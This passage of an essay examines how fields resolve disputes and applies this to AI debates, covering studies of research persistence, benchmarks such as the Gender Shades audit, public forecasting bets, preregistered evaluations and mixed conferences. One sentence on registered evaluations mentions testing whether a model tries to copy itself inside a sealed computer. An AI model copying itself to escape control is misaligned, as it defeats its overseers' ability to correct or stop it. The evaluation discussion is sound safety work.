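A field can also change its opinion even if many of its members don't. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences in the decade up to 2012. Those who had been most successful, or who belonged to established teams, were slower to change direction after the contest. Before 2013, researchers who stuck to their old subjects faced no citation penalty. From 2013 on, a researcher whose new papers were 10 points more similar to their earlier work, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranked about 2 percentile points lower in citations.

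These researchers may have had good reasons to persist, and those who persisted published more papers. The study is observational, so it can't show that changing direction would have helped any particular researcher. But it suggests that the field changed partly because attention shifted to people with less invested in the old methods.

A leading scientist's death can have a similar effect. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the research areas of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active with those of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the area and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though that increase could be due to chance. The growth came from newcomers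 to the area who mostly didn't build on the dead scientist's work.

Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge the stars, who had apparently not used their control of grants or journals to keep challengers out. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's collaborators were close-knit or had influence over funding and publication.

This is evidence of deference, but only indirect evidence that disputes ended, because Azoulay and colleagues didn't check whether the newcomers contradicted the star. They also warn against applying the result to fields with a different structure, and note that earlier studies gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. If the forecasters who expect AI to match the best researchers in 2027 are right, turnover would be far too slow for the AI field. The field can instead make it easier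 to challenge prominent people while they are alive. It has started to do this by taking pseudonymous critics seriously, as Lifland did when he paid titotal for finding errors.

### Shared tests for AI

Both remedies worked because someone who controlled a reward changed what people had to do to get it. Journals offered publication in return for a plan, and the Pentagon offered money in return for accuracy. Nobody had to like or trust the other side. The AI debate has versions of these arrangements, but the people being tested often control the reward.

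Benchmarks are the most common version, and they have changed behavior even between parties on bad terms. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test some months later, all three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had left out, misclassified 31% and 23% of those women. Amazon disputed the method, but the contrast suggests that publishing results on a fixed test led the other companies to improve their programs.

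A shared test needs a task that both sides accept, answers that the contestants can't see, and a scorer with no stake in the result. Many AI benchmarks lack at least one of these. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) objects that the people who build or profit from AI systems also decide how to evaluate them. *Position* (2026), an essay on machine learning research, cites evidence that the choice of test set often decides which method scores best. A company that can choose among dozens of tests can usually find one on which its system does well.

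Even a good benchmark can settle only disagreements about what it measures. The 2012 contest showed that neural networks could label photographs, which skeptics in computer vision had doubted, but it didn't test Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about the nature of thought. Similarly, the Apple puzzles could show whether a model solves a tower of ten disks, but not whether it "reasons". Tests are most useful when someone has made a definite claim that AI can't do something, or that a product treats people equally. They can't settle whether a company should sell a face-recognition program to the police once it works equally well on everyone. Critics who oppose such surveillance may object even more when the program is accurate.

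### Public forecasts with scores

A forecast can test a claim about the near future, as a benchmark tests a claim about the present, if it has a deadline and both sides trust the judge. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought people were exaggerating AI's progress, gave an early version of ChatGPT a D on one of his exams. He bet that no AI would get A's on at least five out of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that March. Caplan had set and graded it himself, so he couldn't blame the result on someone else's questions or grading. He told his readers that, after decades of false alarms, this advance was real.

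Another bet, made at the end of 2024 by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, is still open. It lists ten tasks, such as writing a prize-worthy book. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage would break even on average if AI had a 20 in 22 chance of succeeding, or about 91%, so readers can learn more about his confidence from these terms than from an essay.

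Larger efforts, such as the 2022 forecasting tournament and the grades *AI 2027* gave its own predictions, have produced useful scores but have been less persuasive. The people who take part are already unusually willing to admit mistakes. Politicians and investors who call AI risk a hoax, or say that disaster is certain, rarely attach a date and a number to their claims. They lose little by leaving these out, because their audience doesn't demand them.

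Participants can give exact numbers in forecasts about 2100, but nobody will score them in time to settle the debate. Breaking such a forecast into questions that can be answered sooner helps only a little, as the search for cruxes in 2023 showed.

### Registered evaluations

AI researchers have tried preregistration mostly on a small scale. Workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 reviewed proposals before their authors ran the experiments. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their study of the distraction claim, which protected them from suspicion that they had picked a convenient result. A registered report could have done more if the journal had asked someone who makes the distraction argument to review the plan.

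Large AI companies do something that resembles a registered report. Anthropic, for example, defines in advance which abilities would count as a warning sign in its models. But the company writes the threshold, runs many of the tests and decides how much to publish, whereas a journal that accepts a registered report agrees to publish it whatever the result. To get the same protection, a company would have to let outsiders review the test and the threshold, and commit before the test to publishing the outcome. A skeptic and a safety researcher could both serve as reviewers. They would need to work quickly, because reviews in psychology often take several months, and by then the company could have replaced the model.

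This would suit the arguments over METR, since critics who distrust an evaluator could examine its plan before anyone knew which side the result would favor. It would help less with risks that no one can safely test in full. An evaluator can check whether a model tries to copy itself inside a sealed computer, but has to infer what the model would do with real power. Test results also can't settle how much risk people should accept for a cure for cancer.

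### Conferences that mix the camps

The remaining remedy, joint conferences, addresses disengagement more than hostility. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 to bring together people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms. Such conferences are the easiest of the four remedies to arrange, since they need only a venue, some money and willing attendees, but their effect is the hardest to evaluate because attendees may still go only to their friends' talks.

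In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to 90-minute sessions where they described their work to each other. Two researchers who shared a session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than two who didn't. These researchers weren't feuding, and the experiment measured collaboration rather than criticism, but the result suggests that potential collaborators often just haven't met. IASEAI could run a similar experiment by randomly assigning people from different camps to discussion groups, then counting how often they later cite or correct each other.

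Friendly meetings can also make errors harder to correct. In the 1980s, researchers with Pentagon grants for AI met regularly to present their progress. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, they kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing each other in front of the official who funded them, and he had to judge the projects by how nervous the speakers looked. The contests began partly because this system had failed. A mixed conference would need some sessions where people are expected to find fault with claims, perhaps with published replies from those who made them.

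One advantage of conferences over tests and forecasts is that people can discuss values at them. Data can't settle whether to give priority to future generations or to people whom AI harms today, and two people who understand each other perfectly may still disagree about it. But if they realize that this is where they disagree, neither has to attribute the other's position to funding.
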